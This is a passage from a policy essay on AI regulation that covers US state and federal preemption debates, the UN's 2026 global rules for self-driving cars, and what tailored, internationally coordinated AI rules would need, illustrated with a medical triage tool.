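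The number of bills overstates how much states experiment. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) counts more than 1,500 bills under consideration in 2026, but only 150 became law in 2025. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) finds that the laws that pass are limited in reach and that proposals tend to address specific uses.

States also copy each other. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois all rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. Illinois built on the other two states' laws and added an independent audit, so the rules mostly build on one another rather than conflict. Copying can also spread mistakes, but New Mexico and Virginia considered and rejected bills like Colorado's. ABC News reported an Associated Press finding that legislators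 elsewhere had moved from broad bills to narrower ones.

Colorado's own reversal is weaker evidence that states learn from experience. Legislators responded to real complaints about a vague law, but also to a lawsuit and a federal threat. Because they repealed the law before it took effect, nobody will know whether its yearly assessments would have reduced discrimination or whether the law would have eliminated thousands of jobs.

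The new law could produce better evidence, because officials could compare how often human reviewers overturn automated decisions in Colorado and California and how long each review takes. Colorado's companies must keep records but no longer have to send reports to the attorney general, so someone will have to collect the figures from them.

### What Congress could pass

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Key members of both parties also criticised the bill.

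The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the administration's proposals. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. Most of the duties Colorado imposes fall on companies that use AI, so they would probably survive. Colorado also requires developers to document their tools' risks, and that requirement might not survive, depending on how courts read the bill.

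In November Trahan proposed changing the bill to what she calls "floor preemption", in which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. If states could not exceed the federal rule, their rules would be identical, and companies would pay 110 in the earlier example. A federal floor would let states demand more, so their rules would be nested, and companies would pay 150 or somewhat more.

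Courts would need a way to decide which law is more protective. They could easily rank reporting deadlines, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days. But suppose federal law required developers to publish their own test results, while a state required a confidential outside audit. Each law would provide something the other lacked, and a developer could argue that the state's was weaker because the public learned less.

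The November elections made a strict ban on state laws less likely, but did not give Democrats enough seats to pass their own bill alone. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that they won 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least five Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate if every member voted.

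Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, hopes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto will lead to light regulation that both sides can accept. Trahan's floor is one possible compromise, but the administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and a floor would still let California impose stricter rules. If Congress and the president cannot agree, state laws will remain in force and the Justice Department's task force will have to challenge them one at a time.

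## What a tailored system needs, with driverless cars as the test

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body that meets in Geneva, adopted the first global safety rules for self-driving vehicles. American officials voted for them, while Congress is still arguing over a national standard for AI. Because the rules cover a single technology and countries with very different legal systems voted for the same technical text, they are the best available test of whether governments can tailor AI law to a particular use without each having to write its own rules from scratch.

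The forum acted while fleets were still small. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that companies had about 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025, and that the International Energy Agency expects between 700,000 and three million in major cities by 2035.

The rules cover systems that do all the driving, at least in some conditions. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), this includes a car whose driver may look away on a motorway but must take over when alerted. Separate rules cover cruise control and lane keeping, where the driver stays in charge.

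### What a carmaker has to show

A company that wants to sell a robotaxi for use in Lyon would have to define the taxi's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it will drive itself. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft, lists what the definition must include, such as road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. The company might choose streets with limits of up to 50 kilometres an hour and exclude snow. Narrowing the domain in this way would make safety easier to prove but the taxi less useful. If snow began to fall, the taxi would have to recognise that it was leaving its domain and stop safely.

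The company also needs a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding hazards, approving changes and learning from faults. Auditors check these procedures periodically. The company will update its software many times, so approving one version would give little assurance about later ones. Auditors can, however, judge whether the procedures would catch a bad update.

The company has to test the taxi in simulation, on a track and on public roads, because each method misses something. A simulator can repeat a rare event thousands of times but may get the physics wrong, so the company must also show that it is credible, for example by comparing simulated stopping distances with real ones. A track test uses real brakes and a child-sized dummy, but covers only situations that engineers thought of. Driving on public roads produces situations they didn't think of, but too few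 of them.

A short calculation shows why road tests alone cannot prove that a car is safe. If a fleet drives *n* miles without killing anyone, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about

3 / *n*

deaths per mile. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it does better than this, the fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) = 250 million miles

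without a death. A hundred test cars that each covered 50,000 miles a year would need 50 years.

The company brings its evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that the taxi is acceptably safe for its stated use. A small part of it might look like this:

- Claim: the taxi poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians at night.
- Argument: it detects them early enough to stop, and slows down wherever it cannot see far enough ahead.
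- Evidence: sensor tests, 50,000 simulated crossings, track tests with dummies and records of night driving.

A reviewer can challenge any of these links. For example, the dummies may all have worn light clothing, or the simulated pedestrians may never have run. However, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that a widely used method of diagramming safety cases offers limited guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. A weak case can look as tidy as a strong one, so the reviewer needs enough expertise to tell them apart.

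Once the taxi is in service, the company has to monitor its performance and report safety problems to the authorities. The taxi must also record safety-related data that investigators can retrieve. When regulators can read this data, it is harder for a company to leave facts out of its reports, as Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, did after an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to federal regulators left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the accident.

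### How safe is safe enough

The rules require an automated car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but they do not express this standard as a number. Sidley quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision".

An older UN regulation on automated lane keeping shows what a number could look like. One of its models describes a careful driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and 0.75 seconds more to start braking, and who then slows by up to 7.6 metres per second every second. If we ignore the moment the brakes take to reach full force, this driver can avoid a slower car when the gap is at least

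*d* = 1.15*v* + *v*² / (2 × 7.6)

metres, where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. At a difference of 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres an hour, the gap must be about 18 metres. An automated car that crashed after a cut-in at 25 metres would have done worse than the careful driver, while a crash after a cut-in at 10 metres would not count against it.

Such a formula is much harder to write for a city street, where careful driving may mean slowing down because a ball has rolled out from behind a van. The drafters' guidance therefore leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the standard. According to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, manufacturers may use more than one approach and should take account of national differences.

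This flexibility makes safety cases hard to compare. One company might measure its taxi against crash statistics for all human drivers, including drunk ones, who are involved in about 30 percent of American road deaths. Another might use a model of a sober, attentive driver. The second test would be harder, although both companies could say they had followed the guidance.

### Two legal routes for the same requirements

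The forum voted twice because its members belong to two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, public authorities approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and other members accept the approval. The United States never joined, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks afterwards. The United Nations' 1998 *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* works with either system. Governments clearly wanted the largest markets in it, since the first condition for it to take effect was that at least five parties join, including the European Community, Japan and the United States.

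| Question | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What are the new rules called? | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
| Who belongs? | 62 parties, including the EU, Japan and South Korea | A partly different group, including the United States, China and Canada |
| How do members adopt a text? | By qualified majority | By consensus |
| What happens next? | The rules bind the members that apply them | Each member decides how to put them into its own law |
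| Who reviews the safety case? | An approval authority | An assessor, depending on national law |
| Must other members accept the result? | Yes | No |

The voting rules come from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), which set out how the EU should vote.

If the French authority approves the Lyon taxi under the 1958 Agreement, the company can sell the same model in Japan without another approval. Japan still decides where driverless taxis may carry passengers. In the United States, the French approval has no legal effect, but the company can reuse its tests and most of its safety case.

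Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July that the regulation would become law unless more than one-fifth of them objected within six months. Blocking it would take objections from at least 13 of the 62 parties by the end of January 2027. This seems unlikely, since more than half of the parties voted in June and all of those supported the rules.

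The forum also had to update its older rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the forum amended roughly 90 regulations so that they would still apply to automated cars, including ones without a steering wheel or pedals. For instance, a rule that the driver must be able to see a warning light makes little sense in a car with no driver's seat. Lessig made the same point about applying old rules to the internet.

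### What the vote left open

The United States voted for the text, but Sidley expects that the country "almost certainly will not" write it into American law. One obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and a duty to avoid "unreasonable risk" is hard to express that way. The treaty does not require the country to do so. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the federal road safety agency, explains that a country that cannot adopt a global regulation has to tell the forum why.

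In July NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance instead. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists safety cases and safety management among the possible chapters and gives 31 July 2027 as the closing date for comments. American companies may therefore use the same concepts as their foreign competitors without a federal duty to do so. Those that sell abroad have a commercial reason to follow the global text.

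Countries can also require more than the global text does. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), China told the forum in January that its national rule would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions. The EU has had its own approval rules for automated driving since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The 1958 Agreement, available on the Dutch government site Overheid.nl, allows members to keep such rules alongside the UN ones. These differences cost little if one car can satisfy all the rules, and much more if different cars are needed.

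The work was also slow. It took roughly ten years by Sidley's count, although the group that wrote the text began only in 2019. The EU took about three years to turn its proposal for a general AI law into the AI Act. Tailoring the rule to one product made it easier to agree on the content, but bringing in the United States and China as well as Europe took time.

The technology changed in the meantime. In October 2026 Japan asked the forum to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from interpreting camera images to choosing when to brake. These systems depend less on detailed maps, but investigators may struggle to reproduce a mistake or find its cause. A single model is also harder to fit into a safety case that offers separate evidence for detecting pedestrians and for stopping in time. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated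 vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in safe autonomy, praises the rules for being neutral between technologies. Their neutral wording does not exclude end-to-end systems, but reviewers will have to work out what evidence to ask for.

### Why cars were easier than most AI

A driverless car is a defined product. An inspector can list a robotaxi's sensors, software version and operating conditions, and people generally agree on what counts as a crash. A general chatbot has no similarly defined domain, because its users decide what to discuss. A credit-scoring tool has a clear purpose, but banks in Leeds and Lyon that train it on their own borrowers' data end up with different products.

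Car regulators also had a forum that dates from 1952 and meets three times a year, according to Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*. Its members had spent decades accepting each other's approvals of brakes, tyres and lights before anyone asked them to accept one for driving software. Regulators of hiring software have no such forum, and a new one would need years to build the same trust.

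Finally, governments and carmakers mostly want the same things from driverless cars. No government wants more crashes, and manufacturers want to sell one design in many countries. Better tests would not settle some disputes over other uses of AI. Governments disagree about whether lenders may consider a customer's age, and some don't want chatbots to criticise their leaders.

Medical AI resembles cars most closely, because it has defined products, a widely shared aim, and regulators who have cooperated internationally since the early 1990s. Frontier models resemble cars less, because they have no fixed use and the bodies that test them are only a few years old. To tailor rules for these and other uses, governments would have to build several things that car regulators already had.

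### Shared definitions and measurements

Regulators can use each other's results only if they measure the same things, which is why Park wants common standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) studies earlier efforts to align rules in fields such as nanotechnology and telecommunications. One of its lessons is to settle definitions and measurements early.

Officials can connect existing frameworks with a *crosswalk*, a table that matches the items in one with the items in another. NIST, the American standards agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in January 2023. It has since worked with Singapore on a crosswalk to AI Verify, a Singaporean testing framework, and with Japan on one to Japanese business guidelines. A company that has documented its bias tests for Singapore can look up which parts of the American framework those tests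 address.

But a crosswalk between two frameworks shows which topics both cover, not whether they set the same requirements. Both may call for a fairness test, but if one requires equal selection rates and the other equal sensitivity, a hiring tool could pass one test and fail the other. The crosswalk would show the company that both frameworks cover fairness, but not that its tool would fail one of the tests.

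National AI safety institutes have tried to align their measurements. They formed an international network in November 2024, and the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint trial on one model, Meta's Llama 3.1. Joint tests can show whether institutes get different results because they phrase questions or score answers differently. Governments must still decide how much risk to accept, and institutes without legal powers depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

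Driverless cars show how much work it takes to develop a useful measurement. Deaths are too rare to show how safe a small fleet is, so regulators want warning signs that appear more often. The European Commission told the forum in October that it had tested several such signs on data covering 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best one, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.88 at telling crashes from normal driving, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. That is a good score, but the drivers in the data were human, and automated cars may crash in other ways.

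Even a long-established forum has to keep debating definitions. In May 2026 the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road users", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The question matters because a definition like this can determine what a car must brake for.

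### Mutual recognition

The 1958 Agreement shows that countries can accept each other's approvals of complicated products. Its weakness is that people in one country depend on an authority in another. Switzerland asked whether authorities that accept an approval would also have to meet the new rules' requirements for expertise, and Britain replied that only those that grant one would. A company could therefore get its taxi approved by the least demanding authority and sell it in dozens of countries.

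Volkswagen's diesel cars show what can go wrong when countries accept each other's approvals. European authorities had approved the cars, and other European countries accepted those approvals. But the cars contained software that recognised laboratory tests and cut emissions mainly during them. American regulators, whose separate system had looked like wasteful duplication, exposed the cheating in 2015 after researchers had measured emissions on the road.

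In response, the EU kept mutual recognition but gave the Commission power to test approved vehicles and fine manufacturers, and required member states to carry out more checks of their own. Under a similar agreement on AI products, a country would accept foreign approvals by default but could test a sample of products and suspend those that failed. Companies would avoid most of the repeated work, and authorities would know that others might check their decisions.

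### A common floor

The global car rules set minimum requirements that countries may exceed. This lets China add detailed tests while a country with few engineers uses the basic text. But the minimum can vary between countries if the wording is vague. If one authority accepts a comparison with average drivers and another requires a comparison with careful drivers, the second has set a higher minimum under the same rule.

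Medical regulators have the same difficulty. In October 2021 the American, Canadian and British agencies published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices, and a forum of regulators that also includes the EU issued its own version in January 2025. One principle is that clinical data should represent the device's intended patients. A manufacturer that followed it would probably have noticed that its skin-cancer tool missed 40 percent of melanomas on dark skin.

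However, the principles are not binding and do not specify how many patients from each group a study needs. If a study measures a sensitivity of 60 percent in 100 patients, the true value could plausibly be between about 50 and 70 percent, a range narrow enough to reveal a serious gap. With ten patients, the range would be roughly 30 to 85 percent, and the manufacturer could dismiss a bad result as chance. A useful floor for this kind of device would include a minimum number of patients from each group.

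### A body that assigns uncovered cases

Narrow rules leave some products without an obvious category. When the vehicle forum's experts reviewed the older regulations, they concluded that urban shuttles and delivery robots may need attention as a future category, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports. The forum can deal with these products because its experts had the job of looking for gaps.

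Across fields, often nobody has that job. Four British regulators, responsible for communications, competition, data protection and financial services, cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. In 2024 and 2025 the forum piloted a service that gave companies one informal answer to a question involving several of the four. This helps a bank with a new chatbot but does less for a rejected job applicant, because the equality regulator is not a member and the forum cannot order its members to take a case.

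South Korea shows what happens when agencies disagree. In March 2025, its competition authority fined three mobile phone companies about 114 billion won for coordinating how they competed for customers. The companies said they had been following guidance from the communications regulator. AI companies could face similar conflicts because several Korean agencies already enforce laws that apply to them. The Stimson Center describes the National AI Strategy Committee, launched in September 2025, as a place to coordinate ministries. In February 2026, the committee finished a plan with 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations. A plan can align policies, but when agencies give a company contradictory instructions, someone still needs to decide which one prevails.

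The FDA has a better procedure for assigning products to reviewers, though only among its own centres. A company whose product combines a drug and a device, such as a stent coated with medicine, can ask the agency which centre will lead the review. If the FDA does not answer within 60 days, the company's proposal stands. A government could create an office to assign AI products in a similar way, with a deadline and a default regulator, although letting companies choose the default would invite them to pick the most lenient one. Assigning cases is also harder between agencies than within one, because each agency has its own statute and budget. The office could send a hiring tool to the equality regulator, but only legislators could give that regulator the power to inspect it.

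### Regulators with staff and powers

Reviewing a safety case takes more expertise than applying a fixed test. The inspector has to decide whether 50,000 simulated crossings are realistic, rather than compare a measured braking distance with a limit. New York City's consumer department, which had no expertise in AI or discrimination, could not have reviewed hiring software this way.

Vehicle authorities get much of their expertise from outside. Testing organisations such as Germany's TÜV companies examine vehicles for them, usually at the manufacturer's expense. This gives even small countries access to good engineers, but it also makes the examiners' income depend on the companies they examine. Testing organisations and carmakers also help to interpret the new rules. In October the forum set up a workshop on applying them and chose the TÜV association and the carmakers' international association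 as joint secretaries. Officials from Canada, France and Japan chair the workshop, and they will need enough knowledge of their own to disagree with the secretaries.

Staff also need the power to act on what they find. California could take Cruise's cars off the road quickly because the company needed a state permit to run them. A regulator that could only publish its concerns would have had to rely on the company's cooperation, as Britain's AI Security Institute does with new models.

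### Scheduled review

The car regulators began revising their rules before the rules took effect. They have planned a second phase of work for 2026 to 2028, and Britain has already given them a list of mistakes. Some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no instructions for assessing them, and some assessment instructions don't correspond to any requirement. A manufacturer's compliance with some requirements could therefore go unchecked, and a manufacturer could fail an assessment without having broken a rule.

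In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation's advocacy director calls the rules a beginning and wants them to change as evidence from the road accumulates. South Korea's science ministry has likewise started an early review of the country's general AI law, in which companies, academics and civil society can propose changes, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*.

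Regulators can also review individual products. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) calls this "dynamic certification" and compares it with medicine, where regulators often approve a treatment for a narrow use and widen the approval later. A drone might start with daytime flights over farmland. The authority would allow flights at night or over towns if the drone performed well, and withdraw permission if its performance declined. Regulators could treat the Lyon taxi the same way, allowing it to drive in snow at a later stage.

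This approach works only if success in one setting predicts success in the next. A million kilometres in clear weather provide little evidence about driving in fog, so the authority needs new tests for each extension as well as a good record. Frequent rule changes are also difficult for manufacturers, who design cars years before selling them. Under the 1998 Agreement, every change to the global text also requires consensus, and each country must then decide again what to do about its own law.

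### One triage tool in three countries

Suppose a company makes software that helps nurses in emergency departments decide who should see a doctor first. It uses each patient's age, symptoms, pulse and blood pressure to flag those who may be critically ill. The company wants to sell it in Germany, Britain and the United States.

It can do much of the work once. It can write one description of the tool's purpose and keep one record of its training data. It can run one quality management system, because Europe has long used the international standard ISO 13485 for medical devices and the FDA built its own rules around it in February 2026. It can also run one main clinical study if it recruits enough patients in all three countries and follows the joint principles on representative data.

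The approvals are less unified. In Germany, an independent inspection body has to assess the tool under EU device law. The AI Act will also classify it as high-risk, both as a medical device and because Annex III lists emergency triage. Britain currently accepts medical devices with the EU's CE mark, so the company has to register the tool there but does not need another full approval. The EU does not accept British approvals in return. In the United States, the company needs FDA clearance unless nurses can independently review the basis for the tool's advice. The FDA will not accept the European approval instead, although its reviewers can consider the same study.

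In England, the health service's standards also require safety cases, which carmakers would find familiar. The manufacturer of health software must write a clinical safety case, and the hospital must write another for its own use of the software. The manufacturer can reuse its general argument across hospitals, but only the hospital knows whether its nurses enter blood pressure before or after the tool ranks the patients.

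| Step | How often | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the tool and its training data | Once | The facts are the same everywhere, though the forms differ |
| Set up quality management | Once | All three countries use the same international standard |
| Run the main clinical study | Once | Regulators can use the same data if the study includes their patients |
| Get the tool approved | Twice | Britain accepts the EU's mark, but the FDA does its own review |
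| Meet the AI Act's duties | Once, for Germany | Britain and the United States have no equivalent law |
| Adapt the language and urgency scale | For each country | Nurses and hospitals work differently |
| Test the tool locally and train staff | At every hospital | Patients and procedures differ |
| Monitor results | Continuously, with reports to each country's regulator | A fault in one place may exist in the others |

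Some of the repeated steps are necessary. Many British and German hospitals sort emergency patients with the Manchester scale, which sets a maximum waiting time for each level of urgency. Most American hospitals use a different scale that also considers how many tests and treatments a patient will probably need. A nurse in Leeds and a nurse in Boston could therefore assign the same patient with a broken wrist to different levels without either making a mistake. If the company trained the tool only on American levels, it would have to retrain or adapt it for Leeds.

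Hospitals within one country differ too. Suppose the tool flags 95 percent of critically ill patients and 10 percent of everyone else, and two hospitals each see 200 patients a day.

| | City hospital | Small-town hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Critically ill patients | 20 | 4 |
| Correct flags | 19 | 3.8 |
| False alarms | 18 | 19.6 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 51 percent | 16 percent |

About half of the flags would be correct in the city, but five out of six would be wrong in the small town, and nurses there might begin to ignore them. The small-town hospital could ask the company to make the tool less sensitive, but the tool would then miss more critically ill patients. A regulator in another country can confirm that the tool meets its stated error rates, but it can't decide for the hospital whether to accept more missed patients in exchange for fewer false alarms.

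A hospital could also use the tool outside its approved purpose. If a British hospital put it in a phone app for patients to check their symptoms at home, the device regulator, the care-quality regulator and the data protection authority might all have an interest. The original study would no longer be good evidence, because the nurses in it had measured each patient's pulse. An office that assigned such cases could name one regulator to lead, and that regulator could require a new study before the rollout continued.

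Sharing monitoring results could matter most for patients. Suppose nurses in Leeds notice that the tool gives low priority to women whose heart attacks cause nausea and back pain but little chest pain. Women in Munich and Boston face the same risk, and regulators there should hear about it within days. Medical-device regulators already have common codes for describing faults, so an official in Munich could search for similar reports. But the official would find nothing if the hospital in Leeds had recorded the delays in treatment as nurses' mistakes.
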